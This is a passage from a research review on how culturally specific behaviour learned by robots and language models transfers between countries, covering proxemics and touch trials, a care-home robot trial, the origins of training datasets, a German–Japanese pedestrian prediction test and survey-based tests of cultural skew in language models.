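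Both groups in the cooking study lived in the United States, signed up on the same online platforms and followed the same testing procedure, which makes the comparison cleaner. The study also shows that IRL can detect a fairly small difference. But it did not test an agent in another society, and Latino Americans on these platforms may not resemble people in Latin America.

The researchers also studied only one behaviour, in a game where helping was clearly the generous choice. In many real decisions, values conflict, as they did for the families who hid a diagnosis. Rajesh Rao, the study's senior author, told the University of Washington that a company could fine-tune a model to a culture's values before releasing it there. The experiment gives only limited support for this, since handing over onions is much simpler than the range of situations a commercial model would face. Joseph reports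 that Meltzoff, another of the study's authors, calls the work a "proof of concept".

No independent team appears to have published a replication or detailed criticism by December 2026. Oliveira and colleagues have released their code and data, so others could retrain the agents several times on samples with equal numbers of men and women. Related technical work includes *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Rodiles (2026) reports in *Psychology researcher probes the early seeds of childhood social values* that Cortes Barragan, who co-wrote the cooking study, has received a grant of about $250,000 to study how grandparents and other relatives shape children's values in Indigenous communities in Mexico.

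In the closest follow-up so far, *Caregiver Simpatía Predicts Latino Children's Prosocial Behavior*, Cortes Barragan and Meltzoff (2026) studied differences among Latino families. They tested 100 children aged four to seven in a park in Los Angeles County. Each child could choose a sticker for themselves alone, or one for themselves and one for another child. Their caregivers filled in a questionnaire about *simpatía*, a Latino value that emphasises warmth and avoiding conflict. Among children whose caregivers scored in the lowest quarter, 52% chose a sticker for the other child as well, compared with 96% in the highest quarter.

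These children gave up nothing by sharing, and the study had no comparison group, so it does not show that Latino children are more generous than others. It also does not show that *simpatía* caused the difference. But the families differed widely in a value that researchers often treat as typical of Latino culture. An agent with a single reward function for all Latino people would miss those differences, even if it had learned the average accurately.

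## Trials of robots with people from different countries

Robot trials can show how people react to a machine with another group's habits. The cooking-game study could not, because no people interacted with the agents it trained. People may hold robots to their own society's norms, in which case a robot that learned its manners elsewhere is likely to annoy them. But they may instead treat robots as something other than people, and then even good recordings of local people may be a poor guide to how a robot should behave.

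For almost all the robots in these trials, researchers set the distances, touches and topics of conversation by hand instead of having the robots learn them from recordings. The trials therefore provide evidence about how people react to a robot's behaviour, but little about what a robot would learn.

### How close a robot should come

*Investigating the influence of culture on proxemic behaviors for humanoid robots* (Eresha, Häring and colleagues, 2013) tested whether Arabs would stand closer to robots than Germans, as Hall's classification predicts. Twelve Arabs and twelve Germans, half of them women, each did two tasks with a pair of roughly knee-high Nao robots, which were switched on but did not move or speak. In one task, participants imagined the robots having a friendly conversation and placed one at a comfortable distance from the other. In the other task, they placed the robot and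 then positioned themselves as a third participant in the conversation.

| Average distance | Arab participants | German participants |
|---|---|---|
| Between two robots talking alone | 40 cm | 42 cm |
| Between the robots when the participant joined them | 60 cm | 59 cm |
| Between the participant and the robots | 66 cm | 86 cm |

The groups differed only in where they placed themselves. Eresha and colleagues suggest that neither group regarded the robots as members of its own culture. A norm about personal space may therefore apply to a robot that approaches a person, but not to two robots working side by side.

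The 20 cm difference fits Hall's theory, but the sample was very small. Judging from the published averages and standard deviations, the true difference could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 40 cm, although the researchers' own analysis gave a clearer result. They also do not say which countries the Arab participants came from, which matters because Saudi Arabians preferred one of the largest distances from strangers in the 42-country survey.

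In a follow-up with mostly the same participants, the robots walked up to each person and stopped at 65 cm in one round and 85 cm in the other. The researchers programmed these distances based on the averages in the first study, so the robots were roughly imitating each group. The Arabs were evenly split over which distance they preferred, and so were the Germans.

Many participants were paying attention to things other than distance. The robots spoke gibberish apart from "hello", and two Germans thought the robots were planning an attack. About half of the participants did not notice that the distance had changed. Of the twelve who noticed and had a preference, nine chose their own group's distance. If they had chosen at random, nine or more would have done so about 7% of the time. The researchers singled out these twelve only after finding no difference in the full sample.

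People's attitudes to robots were a better guide to the distance they preferred than where they came from. Those who preferred the closer robots had scored lower on a questionnaire about anxiety towards robots (2.75, compared with 3.68 for those who preferred more distance), while Arabs and Germans had nearly the same average score. A robot that could detect nervousness might have chosen its distance better than one that used only people's origins.

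*Cultural Differences in how an Engagement-Seeking Robot should Approach a Group of People* (Joosse, Poppe and colleagues, 2014) reports a larger online survey of 181 people in China, the United States and Argentina. Chinese participants accepted closer approaches by a robot than Americans did, which contradicts Hall's commonly used classification of Asia as noncontact. Argentines answered more like the Americans, even though they let human strangers come closest in the 42-country survey. A developer who used that survey to set a robot's distance would have expected Argentines to accept the closest approaches. But participants judged the robot's approach only on a screen, a method that may have reversed the ranking of countries in the laptop experiment by Iandolo and colleagues.

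Researchers have added few comparisons since. *Advancing a taxonomy for proxemics in robot social navigation* (Nahum, Edan and Oron-Gilad, 2025) reviews 34 experiments from 2020 to 2024 on the space people need around robots. It lists culture among the factors that matter, but matches none of the experiments to that factor. Most participants were students or other young people, and only one experiment took place outdoors. *PopNavShift* (2026), a paper on how robots cope with changes in pedestrians' behaviour, still cites the Augsburg study and the comparison of walkers in the United States and Israel as evidence of cultural differences.

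### Collisions in the United States and Israel

Xiao and colleagues made that comparison without a robot, by repeating in Israel an American study of how pedestrians use one another's gaze. In each country, a local member of the research team walked towards a pedestrian in a busy passage on a university campus. About a metre away, the walker stepped left or right while looking either in that direction or the opposite one. The researchers recorded a "full" conflict if the two gently bumped into each other, and a "partial" one if they brushed past each other or swerved abruptly.

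| Country and walker's gaze | Encounters | Full conflict | Partial conflict | No conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, towards the step | 60 | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| US, away from the step | 85 | 3% | 45% | 52% |
| Israel, towards the step | 52 | 23% | 8% | 69% |
| Israel, away from the step | 48 | 54% | 19% | 27% |

These percentages amount to about 3 full bumps in 145 American encounters and 38 in 100 Israeli ones. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

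Xiao and colleagues also report far fewer partial conflicts in Israel than in the United States, but their figures for Israel are inconsistent. The Israeli total is about 13 when they sort the encounters by gaze, but about 45 when they sort the same encounters by the direction of the step. The American total is about 53 either way, or 37% of encounters, so Israel's rate of partial conflicts was either much lower than the American rate or somewhat higher.

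The paper begins by calling the United States "contact-averse" and Israel "contact-tolerant". The bumps support these labels only partly, because they show that contact happened, and nobody asked the pedestrians whether they minded it. A misleading gaze more than doubled the rate of bumps in Israel, which suggests that pedestrians there were watching the walker's eyes to avoid a collision. The partial conflicts aren't clear evidence for the labels either, because they include both brushes, which are contact, and swerves, which are attempts to avoid it.

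Other differences could have contributed. The American encounters took place in a hallway and the Israeli ones on a stretch of pavement, and the walkers were different people, who may have differed in how readily they gave way. Americans also seemed to expect others to keep to the right. Conflicts occurred in 46% of the American encounters when the walker stepped left and 31% when the walker stepped right, while in Israel the side made little difference. Without a shared rule, two people are more likely to choose the same side. But the lack of a shared rule cannot be the whole explanation, because Americans almost always avoided a full bump even when the walker stepped left.

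A robot that learned from the Israeli encounters might need to expect people to give way late, but it would be risky for a heavy robot to conclude that it is allowed to bump into them.

### Robots that touch people

Few experiments involve a robot that initiates touch, and most of them take place in one country. *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context* (Chen, King and colleagues, 2013), which expands on a 2011 conference paper, describes an experiment with 56 students at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Each student lay on a hospital bed beside a robot nurse, which placed a towel-covered plate on the student's forearm and slid it about 14 cm in each direction, pressing lightly. The experimenters had programmed the movement by hand and had not told the students that the robot would touch them.

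The robot told half of the students that it was cleaning their arm. It told the others that everything would be all right and that they were doing well. One of the 28 students in the cleaning group agreed that they would have preferred not to be touched, compared with ten of the 28 in the comforting group. A spoken warning before the touch made the students' reactions worse, which the researchers had not expected. All 56 students let the robot touch them a second time.

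The robot moved the same way with both groups, so recordings of its path and pressure would also be the same. What mattered to the students was the purpose they thought the touch had, and a system that learned touch from such recordings would miss this. Chen and colleagues accepted only US citizens who were native English speakers, so the experiment cannot show whether people elsewhere would also prefer a touch meant for cleaning to one meant for comfort.

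At a laboratory in Kyoto, Shiomi, Shinozawa and colleagues (2016) found that people put more effort into a dull task when a robot touched them, and also when they touched the robot. The two experiments used different robots, tasks and measures, so they cannot show that Japanese people like a robot's touch more than Americans do.

Researchers often keep culture constant or make assumptions about it. *Situated Haptic Interaction* (2025) recruited 32 Chinese participants with similar backgrounds so that they would interpret emotions consistently. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) recruited northern Europeans and Asians in Belgium and assumed that most of them came from a low-contact culture. In the 45-country touch survey, however, Belgians were far more likely than South Koreans to have touched a female friend.

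In *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction*, Ren and Belpaeme (2025) compared two countries, but without a robot. They asked three of OpenAI's older language models to describe touches on the forearm that would express 12 emotions in a Chinese context, a Belgian context or no particular context. For anger, one Belgian version was a swift slap on the back of the hand, while a Chinese version was a quick, firm drag down the arm. Ninety people read the descriptions, imagined the touch, guessed the emotion and judged whether the touch was appropriate.

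Chinese and Belgian readers each recognised six of the 12 emotions more often than chance when the descriptions were meant for their own culture. They recognised only one or two when the descriptions were meant for the other culture. The paper is inconsistent about which ones, apparently because a table swaps the two groups' percentages for these descriptions. Readers were also more likely to find touches inappropriate when they were meant for the other culture.

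Language models generated the touches, so this is weaker evidence for local norms than it looks. The descriptions may exaggerate the difference between Belgian and Chinese behaviour, and a stereotype can be easy to recognise. A third group of 18 readers, given descriptions written for no particular culture, recognised the same six emotions about as often as the matched groups did. Tailoring a touch to the reader's culture therefore had no obvious benefit over leaving culture out, although tailoring it to the wrong culture made the emotions harder to recognise.

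Readers also had different standards for touches by people and touches by robots. When Chinese readers judged touches written for a Chinese context, they found 29% inappropriate when the robot touched a person and 12% when a person touched the robot. Recordings of people touching one another would not show this difference.

### A care-home robot with cultural knowledge

*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested a robot that had explicit knowledge of its users' cultures with 33 residents of eight care homes in England and one in Japan. Of these residents, 15 identified as English, 15 as Indian and three as Japanese. The Indian residents lived in England, so the trial mostly compared cultural groups within one country.

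The researchers assigned residents at random to one of three groups. Twelve received Pepper, a humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall, loaded with a database about their culture. Eleven received the same robot with a smaller, generic database, and ten received their usual care without a robot. Residents with a robot could use it for up to 18 hours over two weeks to talk, play games, listen to music or call their families. Neither these residents nor the staff knew which database a robot had.

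The researchers wrote the cultural knowledge by hand. With an English resident, the first version might wave and bring up football or the Second World War. The generic version guessed, so it might bow and ask the same person about sumo wrestling. In the second week, both versions adapted to the resident's answers. The first version also generalised from them, so if a resident liked sumo, it would try other aspects of Japanese culture.

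The main measures were a health questionnaire, a loneliness scale and residents' ratings of the robot's cultural competence. The clearest results were for emotional wellbeing, which the health questionnaire scores from 0 to 100.

| Group | Residents | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with cultural knowledge | 12 | 83.0 | 89.3 |
| Generic robot | 11 | 74.2 | 74.9 |
| No robot | 10 | 82.8 | 67.6 |

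Wellbeing was significantly better among residents with the culturally informed robot than among those with no robot. It was also significantly better among residents with either robot than among those with none. These comparisons include the effects of everything that came with a robot, such as company, entertainment, novelty and attention from researchers. Much of the difference also came from the 15-point drop among residents without a robot. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some of these residents may have been disappointed to see their neighbours get one.

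Only the comparison between the two robots shows the effect of cultural knowledge, and it found no significant difference. The difference was close to significant on two scores from the health questionnaire, the mental health total and one of the scales included in it, which measured how much emotional problems limited residents' daily activities. On that scale, scores fell from 88 to 61 with the generic robot, meaning residents felt more limited, and rose from 86 to 90 with the robot that had cultural knowledge. These two results are weak evidence because one score is part of the other, and the trial compared about a dozen scores among very few residents. Loneliness did not change significantly in any group.

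Residents seemed to notice little difference between the robots. After one week, before either version had adapted to the individual, they gave the culturally informed robot 20.8 out of 28 for cultural competence and the generic one 19.5. After two weeks, the scores were 22.4 and 21.3. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The trial did not demonstrate a useful benefit, but it was too small to rule one out.

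Middlesex University's *Culturally competent robots could improve mental health and loneliness in older people* (2020) said the evaluation had demonstrated that such robots "can improve mental health". The comparison with no robot supports that claim, but it does not show that cultural competence caused the improvement. The generic robot was also a mild comparison, because the researchers deliberately avoided making it culturally incompetent. A robot that applied Japanese manners to an Indian resident might have done worse, as the mismatched touches did in the study by Ren and Belpaeme.

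The trial also involved little of what a robot would learn from recordings of carers. Pepper gave no physical help and stayed in one place during each session, and residents could say how close they wanted it to be. Its cultural knowledge was mainly about greetings and topics of conversation, where a wrong guess does little harm because the resident can say no.

How a robot speaks may matter more than what it talks about. In an experiment by Rau, Li and Li (2009), cited by Eresha and colleagues, Chinese participants found a robot more likeable, trustworthy and credible when it communicated implicitly rather than explicitly, while German participants were less likely to accept its recommendations.

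### Imagined and live encounters

Surveys are a cheap way to compare countries, so they have the largest samples. *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (Zeng, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 176 Germans and 169 Japanese people. Participants saw a picture of an autonomous cleaning robot about a metre tall, with a description of an encounter, and were then asked whether they would accept such robots in their city. Germans were slightly more accepting, averaging 5.74 out of 7 compared with 5.44 for Japanese participants. If the answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen German would be more accepting than a randomly chosen Japanese person about 56% of the time.

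Japanese participants reported more fear and a greater sense of threat than German participants, but also expected to enjoy meeting the robot more. The differences between the groups may partly come from how people use rating scales. On 13 of the 16 measures with a seven-point scale, including acceptance and all three kinds of threat, the Japanese average was closer to the midpoint than the German one. A habit of avoiding extreme answers would lower high scores and raise low ones, making Japanese participants appear less accepting and more threatened. Both groups averaged 5.04 on social norms about such robots.

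*Social Robots on a Global Stage* (Lim, Rooksby and Cross, 2020) reviews two decades of research on culture and social robots and finds that the relationships between them are too complex to reduce to a contrast between East and West. The studies also differ in how real the encounter was and where the robot's behaviour came from.

| Study | Participants | Encounter | Source of the robot's behaviour |
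|---|---|---|---|
| Eresha and colleagues, first study | 12 Arabs, 12 Germans | Live, with motionless robots | Participants placed the robots |
| Eresha and colleagues, follow-up | 12 Arabs, 12 Germans | Live, with moving robots | Set by hand from the first study's averages |
| Joosse and colleagues | 181 people in three countries | Online | Set by hand |
| Chen and colleagues | 56 Americans | Live touch | Set by hand |
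| Papadopoulos and colleagues | 33 care-home residents | Live, over two weeks | Set by hand, then adapted to each person |
| Ren and Belpaeme | 90 people, mostly Chinese or Belgian | Imagined from text | Written by language models |
| Zeng and colleagues | 345 people in two countries | Imagined from a picture | No behaviour shown |

Imagined encounters help researchers find out what people expect and test touches that would be unpleasant or unsafe in person. But participants are likely to pay attention to the details the researcher provides, because they have no others. In a real encounter, the robot's voice, gaze and jerky movements can distract them from a difference of 20 cm. In the Augsburg trial, for example, Arabs and Germans chose different distances from robots that stood still, but when the robots walked up to them, about half did not notice which distance the robots had kept.

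The live studies deserve more weight as evidence of how people react, but they are too small to measure a modest cultural difference. No published trial appears to have tested the case that matters most for transfer, in which people in two countries each meet a robot trained on recordings from their own country and one trained on recordings from the other. Such a trial could show whether people notice that a robot was trained on another country's recordings and whether they mind.

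## Where recorded behaviour comes from and how models trained on it travel

Four people with joysticks steered robots around the University of Texas at Austin to show how a robot should behave among pedestrians. Each driver walked about two metres behind the robot, along pavements, through doorways and, on two match days, past crowds near the football stadium. Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022) released the 8.7 hours of recordings in *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* so that others could train robots on them. Two of the four drivers co-wrote the paper, and the people they met were mostly students and university staff.

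A robot can therefore carry habits from one American campus to wherever a developer uses it. In the abstract of *Learning Social Navigation from Demonstrations with Conditional Neural Processes* (2022), researchers argue that hand-written rules are unrealistic because the social side of navigation differs between societies. However, they trained their navigation model on 30 encounters hand-picked from SCAND, all of which took place in Austin.

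### The places behind public datasets

Universities are a common setting for such recordings. Much research on pedestrians' paths uses the ETH, UCY and Stanford Drone datasets, which show people from above. ETH and UCY are named after universities in Zurich and Cyprus. For *JRDB*, Martín, Patel and colleagues (2019) drove a robot around a campus to record the people near it.

Other datasets cover more of the world. *Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021) contains video from head-mounted cameras that people in nine countries wore for one to ten hours at a time. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) combines 60 existing datasets of robots handling objects.

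| Dataset | Assembled by | Where | Amount | Whose behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JRDB | Martín and colleagues | 30 spots on one campus | 64 minutes | People near a robot |
| SCAND | Karnan and colleagues | One campus in Austin | 8.7 hours | Four people steering robots |
| Ego4D | Grauman and colleagues | 74 places in nine countries | 3,670 hours | 931 camera wearers |
| Open X-Embodiment | O'Neill and colleagues | 34 robotics laboratories | Over 1 million robot movements | 22 kinds of robot |

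Even Ego4D is skewed in whom and what it recorded. Most camera wearers lived in cities or college towns, and because of the pandemic they filmed a lot of cooking and cleaning and few public events. Grauman and colleagues consulted a US government survey of how Americans spend their time to decide which activities to cover. This made the list of activities partly American, though participants were free to do what they liked and carried out the activities in their own way. Crowdworkers at two sites in Africa wrote the video descriptions, which Grauman and colleagues expect to reflect local word choices. A later project, *Ego-Exo4D* (2023), recorded skilled activities in 13 cities in Japan, Colombia, Canada, India, Singapore and the United States.

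The researchers behind Open X-Embodiment work at institutions in North America, Europe, East Asia and Australia, though some of the robots may have been elsewhere. Location probably matters less for this dataset than for SCAND, because most of the robots' skills involve picking things up and putting them down, and the grip needed to hold a can doesn't depend on local norms.

Driving datasets can be as local as the campus ones. *TrajFusionNet* (2025) describes JAAD and PIE as the most popular datasets for predicting whether a pedestrian is about to cross the road. The PIE team filmed only in Toronto, in clear weather. Larger driving datasets such as nuScenes and Waymo Open are mainly for perception and planning, according to *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (2025).

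A system trained on skewed recordings is likely to behave in a skewed way, but an audit of where the recordings were made cannot show that it does. For example, one strategy the drivers in Austin used was to keep to the right. A robot trained on recordings of their driving could copy that habit, or it could learn only to slow down near people, which would suit most places.

People on one campus also differ in how they steer a robot. Karnan and colleagues trained a program to tell which of two people was steering, using ten-second pieces of recordings from the same route. It was right 74% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They conclude that there is more than one polite way to drive a robot. They tested the program on only four trips, so it may have picked up other differences between them, such as how busy the route was. Still, SCAND has so few drivers that a developer who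 compared it with recordings from another country could easily mistake personal habits for national ones.

### Paid filming of household chores

Companies that want robots to do housework need far more data than universities have collected, and in 2025 and 2026 they began paying people to film themselves. *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, CNN) describes a Californian supplier, Micro1, which receives more than 160,000 hours of video a month from about 4,000 people in 71 countries. That monthly total is over 40 times the length of Ego4D. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) reports that people across India earn money this way. Indian factory workers also wear cameras that record their every movement (DW, *India's workers train AI that may replace them*, 2026).

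What ends up in such a video depends on the supplier as well as the worker's home. Micro1 sends each person filming instructions and a list of tasks, such as cooking, gardening and pet care, but also encourages them to experiment. In *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026), a worker for Objectways, a supplier with offices in India and the United States, explains that the app sounds a warning when the camera cannot see the worker's hands. Someone who normally folds clothes in her lap might have to hold them up. Objectways founder Ravi Rajalingam told Yang that only about half of the footage he receives is usable, so these checks also affect whose habits the robot learns from.

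The objects used in a recording also affect how much it shows of local habits. A photograph in the newspaper Dawn shows an Objectways worker with a camera on her head, arranging coloured blocks at the company's office. Her recording comes from India but probably contains little that is specific to Indian homes. A video of her sweeping her own floor with her own broom would contain more. If a developer stored only the country with each video, both would count equally as Indian data. To tell them apart, the developer would also need to keep the instructions and a note of who supplied the objects. It would also need to keep the rejected videos, which could show whether the checks remove local ways of doing things.

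Rajalingam says that 90% of his customers are in the United States, and that some pay extra for footage from American homes, where workers can cost three times as much as in India or Vietnam. He attributes this to differences in kitchens and brooms between countries. That concern is about objects and rooms more than manners, but local footage would also capture some local manners.

Some of the data is collected outside homes. China has announced plans for at least 60 robot training centres, and Tesla trains its humanoid robot at its own site in California. Marco Wang, an analyst in Shanghai, told Yang that some Japanese and South Korean businesses collect data in South-East Asia because labour is cheaper there. In those cases, the workers and the people setting their tasks come from different societies.

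So far, this footage shows little of how people treat one another. "We haven't even gotten to human interactions," Arian Sadeghi, who runs robotics data at Micro1, told Yang. He also expects the industry to need recordings from nursing homes and hospitals. Norms about touch and help would matter much more there than in a video of someone washing up.

### A test between Germany and Japan

A transfer test trains a model on data from one country and measures its errors on data from another. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues, 2024) did this with data from a virtual street. Sixty people in Saarbrücken and 60 in Tokyo wore headsets and physically walked across a two-lane road 60 times each. The virtual cars drove at 30 km/h, with gaps of 2.5 to 8.5 seconds between them. Some trials had a zebra crossing, where cars stopped for people,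 and others had virtual pedestrians who crossed first.

The participants in Japan were more cautious. Away from the zebra crossing, their median wait was 12.7 seconds, compared with 9.5 in Germany, and on average they chose slightly longer gaps. When a virtual pedestrian crossed in a risky four-second gap, the German participants' median gap fell from 6.5 to 5.5 seconds. The Japanese median stayed at 6.5, although some Japanese participants followed too.

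Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict which gap a person would choose, whether they would use the zebra crossing and what path they would take. The table compares neural networks trained on local people, on people from the other country and on both groups together, without labels. The researchers tested the local and pooled models on people who were not in the training data.

| Prediction | Tested in | Local model | Imported model | Pooled model |
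|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (average error) | Germany | 1.13 s | 1.10 s | 1.08 s |
| | Japan | 1.03 s | 1.07 s | 1.05 s |
| Use of the zebra crossing (share wrong) | Germany | 6.3% | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| | Japan | 5.5% | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Path, predicted before the person steps out (average error) | Germany | 0.74 m | 0.74 m | 0.69 m |
| | Japan | 0.84 m | 1.21 m | 0.81 m |
| Path, predicted as the person steps out (average error) | Germany | 0.45 m | 0.46 m | 0.43 m |
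| | Japan | 0.48 m | 0.53 m | 0.46 m |

An imported model has to be compared with a local one on the same people, because some people are easier to predict than others. The German gap model made smaller errors in Japan than in Germany, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to more consistent behaviour among the Japanese participants. A model trained in Japan did slightly better there, so the German model did not transfer perfectly despite its smaller errors.

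The gap models lost little accuracy when moved between countries, but they were not very accurate to begin with. All of them were wrong by about a second, which makes it hard to detect a difference in norms when the average gaps people chose in the two countries differed by less than half a second.

The path models show a clearer loss of accuracy, but only when moved from Germany to Japan. In Japan, the German model's error was 44% larger than the Japanese model's, and it reached almost two metres for people who crossed directly instead of using the zebra crossing. The Japanese model did as well in Germany as the German one. One possible reason is that about 4.6% of the Germans who did not start on the zebra crossing switched to it partway across, so a model trained on them may predict detours that the Japanese participants rarely made.

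Most of this loss disappeared when the model was given slightly longer observations of each person, along with the positions of the cars and the zebra crossing as the person stepped out. The German model's disadvantage in Japan fell from 37 cm to 5 cm.

Adding local data also helped. The pooled model made smaller errors than the local one in seven of the eight comparisons. But it had nearly twice as much training data, so the result does not show that foreign data is as useful as the same amount of extra local data. Giving the model each person's country of origin improved its predictions of paths but made its predictions of gaps slightly worse in Germany. Unlabelled pooling did more harm in the example of Argentines and Romanians because that robot had no information about the person in front of it. These models were given how long each person had waited and which gaps they had turned down,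 so they could identify a cautious person of either nationality.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with participants in the same age range and concluded that culture explains the differences. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, since 60 people in one city may differ from 60 in another in many ways besides age. Traffic direction could also matter. In an example in the paper, cars in the nearer lane come from the left, as in Germany, while in Japan they come from the right. If participants in Tokyo saw the same traffic, some of their caution may have come from looking the wrong way first. Both groups may also have been bolder because a virtual car cannot hurt anyone.

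These models also predict what pedestrians will do rather than determine how a machine should behave. A car with a poor model might brake too late or for no reason, but prediction error does not measure whether the car gives way as local people expect.

### Causes that real streets mix together

Real streets differ between countries in much more than people's norms. Bokkasam and colleagues filmed over 100 hours of driving in a crowded South Asian city for a dataset of Indian traffic, which they used to evaluate eight models that predict whether a pedestrian will cross. PCPA, the best of the eight on the Indian data, scored 0.71, compared with 0.86 on the Toronto data and 0.79 on JAAD. The score is the chance that a model rates a random pedestrian who crosses as more likely to cross than a random one who does not, so guessing would score 0.5.

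The comparison mainly shows that pedestrians on these Indian streets are harder to predict. It is not a clean test of how a model trained in Toronto would do in India, because the Indian dataset has its own training portion. Norms may be one reason for the difficulty. Bokkasam and colleagues explain that drivers there rarely give way, even at marked crossings, so pedestrians keep adjusting their speed and path. But they attribute this to weak enforcement of traffic rules, and many of the streets have no signals or crossings, so a pedestrian from Toronto might soon learn to cross the same way.

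Some other causes are easier to check. The Toronto data contains no night scenes, and PCPA scored 0.74 on the Indian data by day and 0.65 at night. Darkness explains only about 3 of the 15 points between India and Toronto. Hidden pedestrians explain even less, since the score was 0.72 when nothing blocked the view and 0.71 when something did. The car's movement probably matters too. The car was often standing still in the Toronto data, which makes pedestrians easier to follow, while its median speed in India was 30 km/h.

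The camera and the scene can cause large errors by themselves. *Human Trajectory Forecasting with Explainable Behavioral Uncertainty* (2023) compares models that predict walkers' paths in the Stanford Drone Dataset. Y-net had an average error of 7.9 pixels after training on Stanford data and 30.6 after training on the ETH and UCY datasets. The error of another model, built around a physical description of how pedestrians move, rose only from 6.5 to 6.7. If walkers at Stanford followed very different norms, both models should have got much worse, so Y-net had probably learned something about the places in its training videos.

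Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022) found in *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* that leading models did poorly on datasets they had not trained on, even when they did well on the ones they had. Poor results on a new dataset are therefore weak evidence of a cultural difference.

### A comparison that would isolate norms

To find out how much of a loss comes from norms, researchers would have to keep the other causes the same in both countries.

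| Cause | How it can affect a test | How to keep it the same |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Cars must stop at a crossing in only one country | Choose places with the same right-of-way rule |
| Street layout | Signals remove the need to negotiate | Use matched crossings or one virtual street |
| Crowding | People pass close because there is no room | Compare moments with equally dense crowds |
| Camera position | The same step covers more pixels from lower down | Use the same height and angle, and measure in metres |

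No two real streets match perfectly, so the test also needs a measure of what a model loses by moving at all. Suppose researchers want to know how a model from country A does in a town in country B. They could train a second model in another town in B, with the same number of people and hours, and test both on the same pedestrians. The loss associated with the country is then

error of the model from A − error of the model from the other town in B

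If the model from A is wrong by 1.2 metres, the model from the other town by 1.0 and a local model by 0.8, then moving between towns in the same country accounts for 0.2 of the 0.4 metres of added error. The other 0.2 metres is the most that national norms could account for, provided the remaining differences between the countries make prediction harder. Repeating the test with several towns in each country would show whether the gap between countries is larger than the usual variation between towns.

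Researchers could also record people who have moved to another country. If Japanese people who had just arrived in Germany still waited as long as people in Tokyo, that would suggest the habit comes from the person rather than the street. If they soon crossed like Germans, the street or the law may have produced the difference, or they may have picked up the local norm. Asking them why they waited might help separate those explanations.

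Results for walking may not apply to touch or care. If a model accurately predicted how nurses in one country touch patients, its errors in another country would show that nurses there touch patients differently, but not whether patients there would mind being touched as they are in the first country.

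## Tests of cultural skew in language models

Researchers can see who appears in the videos that a robot learned from, but they can rarely read the text and ratings that went into a commercial language model, so they test its answers instead. Some tests measure a model's default, meaning the values or norms in its answers when nobody has named a country. Others measure how accurately it describes a named country, or which country it uses as an example. A model can accurately describe what Egyptians think about a question and still, by default, answer it as an American would.

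### Survey questions

In the most common test, researchers give a model questions from an opinion survey and compare its answers with people's. Many use the World Values Survey. Its latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025).

The comparison often uses the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which reduces ten of the survey's questions to two scores. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival to self-expression values. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) describes the procedure for 88 countries. A statistical method called principal component analysis finds the combinations of answers that best separate the countries. The researchers then apply the same weights to the model's answers, which gives the model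 its own point on the map, at coordinates (x, y). Its distance from a country is

√[(x of model − x of country)² + (y of model − y of country)²]

The ten questions cover matters such as religion, trust and national pride. None of them asks about touch, personal space or helping.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) summarises the early tests. In 2023, Atari and colleagues collected 1,000 answers to each survey question from GPT-3.5 and compared them with the answers of people in 65 nations. In 2024, Tao and colleagues put ten questions to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that the default answers reflected Western European values.

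*The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) reports a similar test of newer models. The table shows how much the models' default answers differed from those of people in six countries. Lower numbers mean more similar answers.

| Country | GPT-5 | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 87 | 52 |
| India | 187 | 168 |
| Iran | 202 | 154 |
| France | 205 | 153 |
| China | 237 | 258 |
| Japan | 255 | 252 |

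DeepSeek is a Chinese company, but its model was closest to the United States and furthest from China among the six countries compared. Neither model was noticeably closer to France than to Iran, so "Western" is too broad a description of this skew. The models could be closer still to a country outside the comparison, such as Canada.

The measured distance between a model's values and a country's can depend on how researchers calculate it. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4's answers to the Values Survey Module, a questionnaire, matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones. The formula for each score on that questionnaire includes a constant that the researcher chooses. Suppose a model scores 20 before the constant is added, and two countries have published scores of 40 and 70. A constant of 20 would make the model's score match the first country's exactly,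 while a constant of 50 would make it match the second's. The same problem affects any distance between a model and published scores on that questionnaire.

A different method gives less support to the idea of an American default. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) compares a model's answer in a neutral conversation with its answer when the user adds "I am from" and a country. If the addition rarely changes the answer, the model's default may already suit that country. The United States was not the closest country to any model's default, and it was the most distant for one Qwen model and one Gemma model. But the results for each country are uncertain, and an answer can change for other reasons. For example, a model trained on a lot of text about the United States may have more American details to add.

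The newest models in these survey tests have learned a good deal about named countries. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compares the positions that four models gave 40 countries on the cultural map with surveys from several periods. The models placed countries more accurately than they traced changes in those countries' values. The map is widely published, so the models may have learned some of these positions directly. A model could also place a country well on these ten questions but give poor answers about everyday customs there, such as how people greet a neighbour.

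### Which country a model chooses

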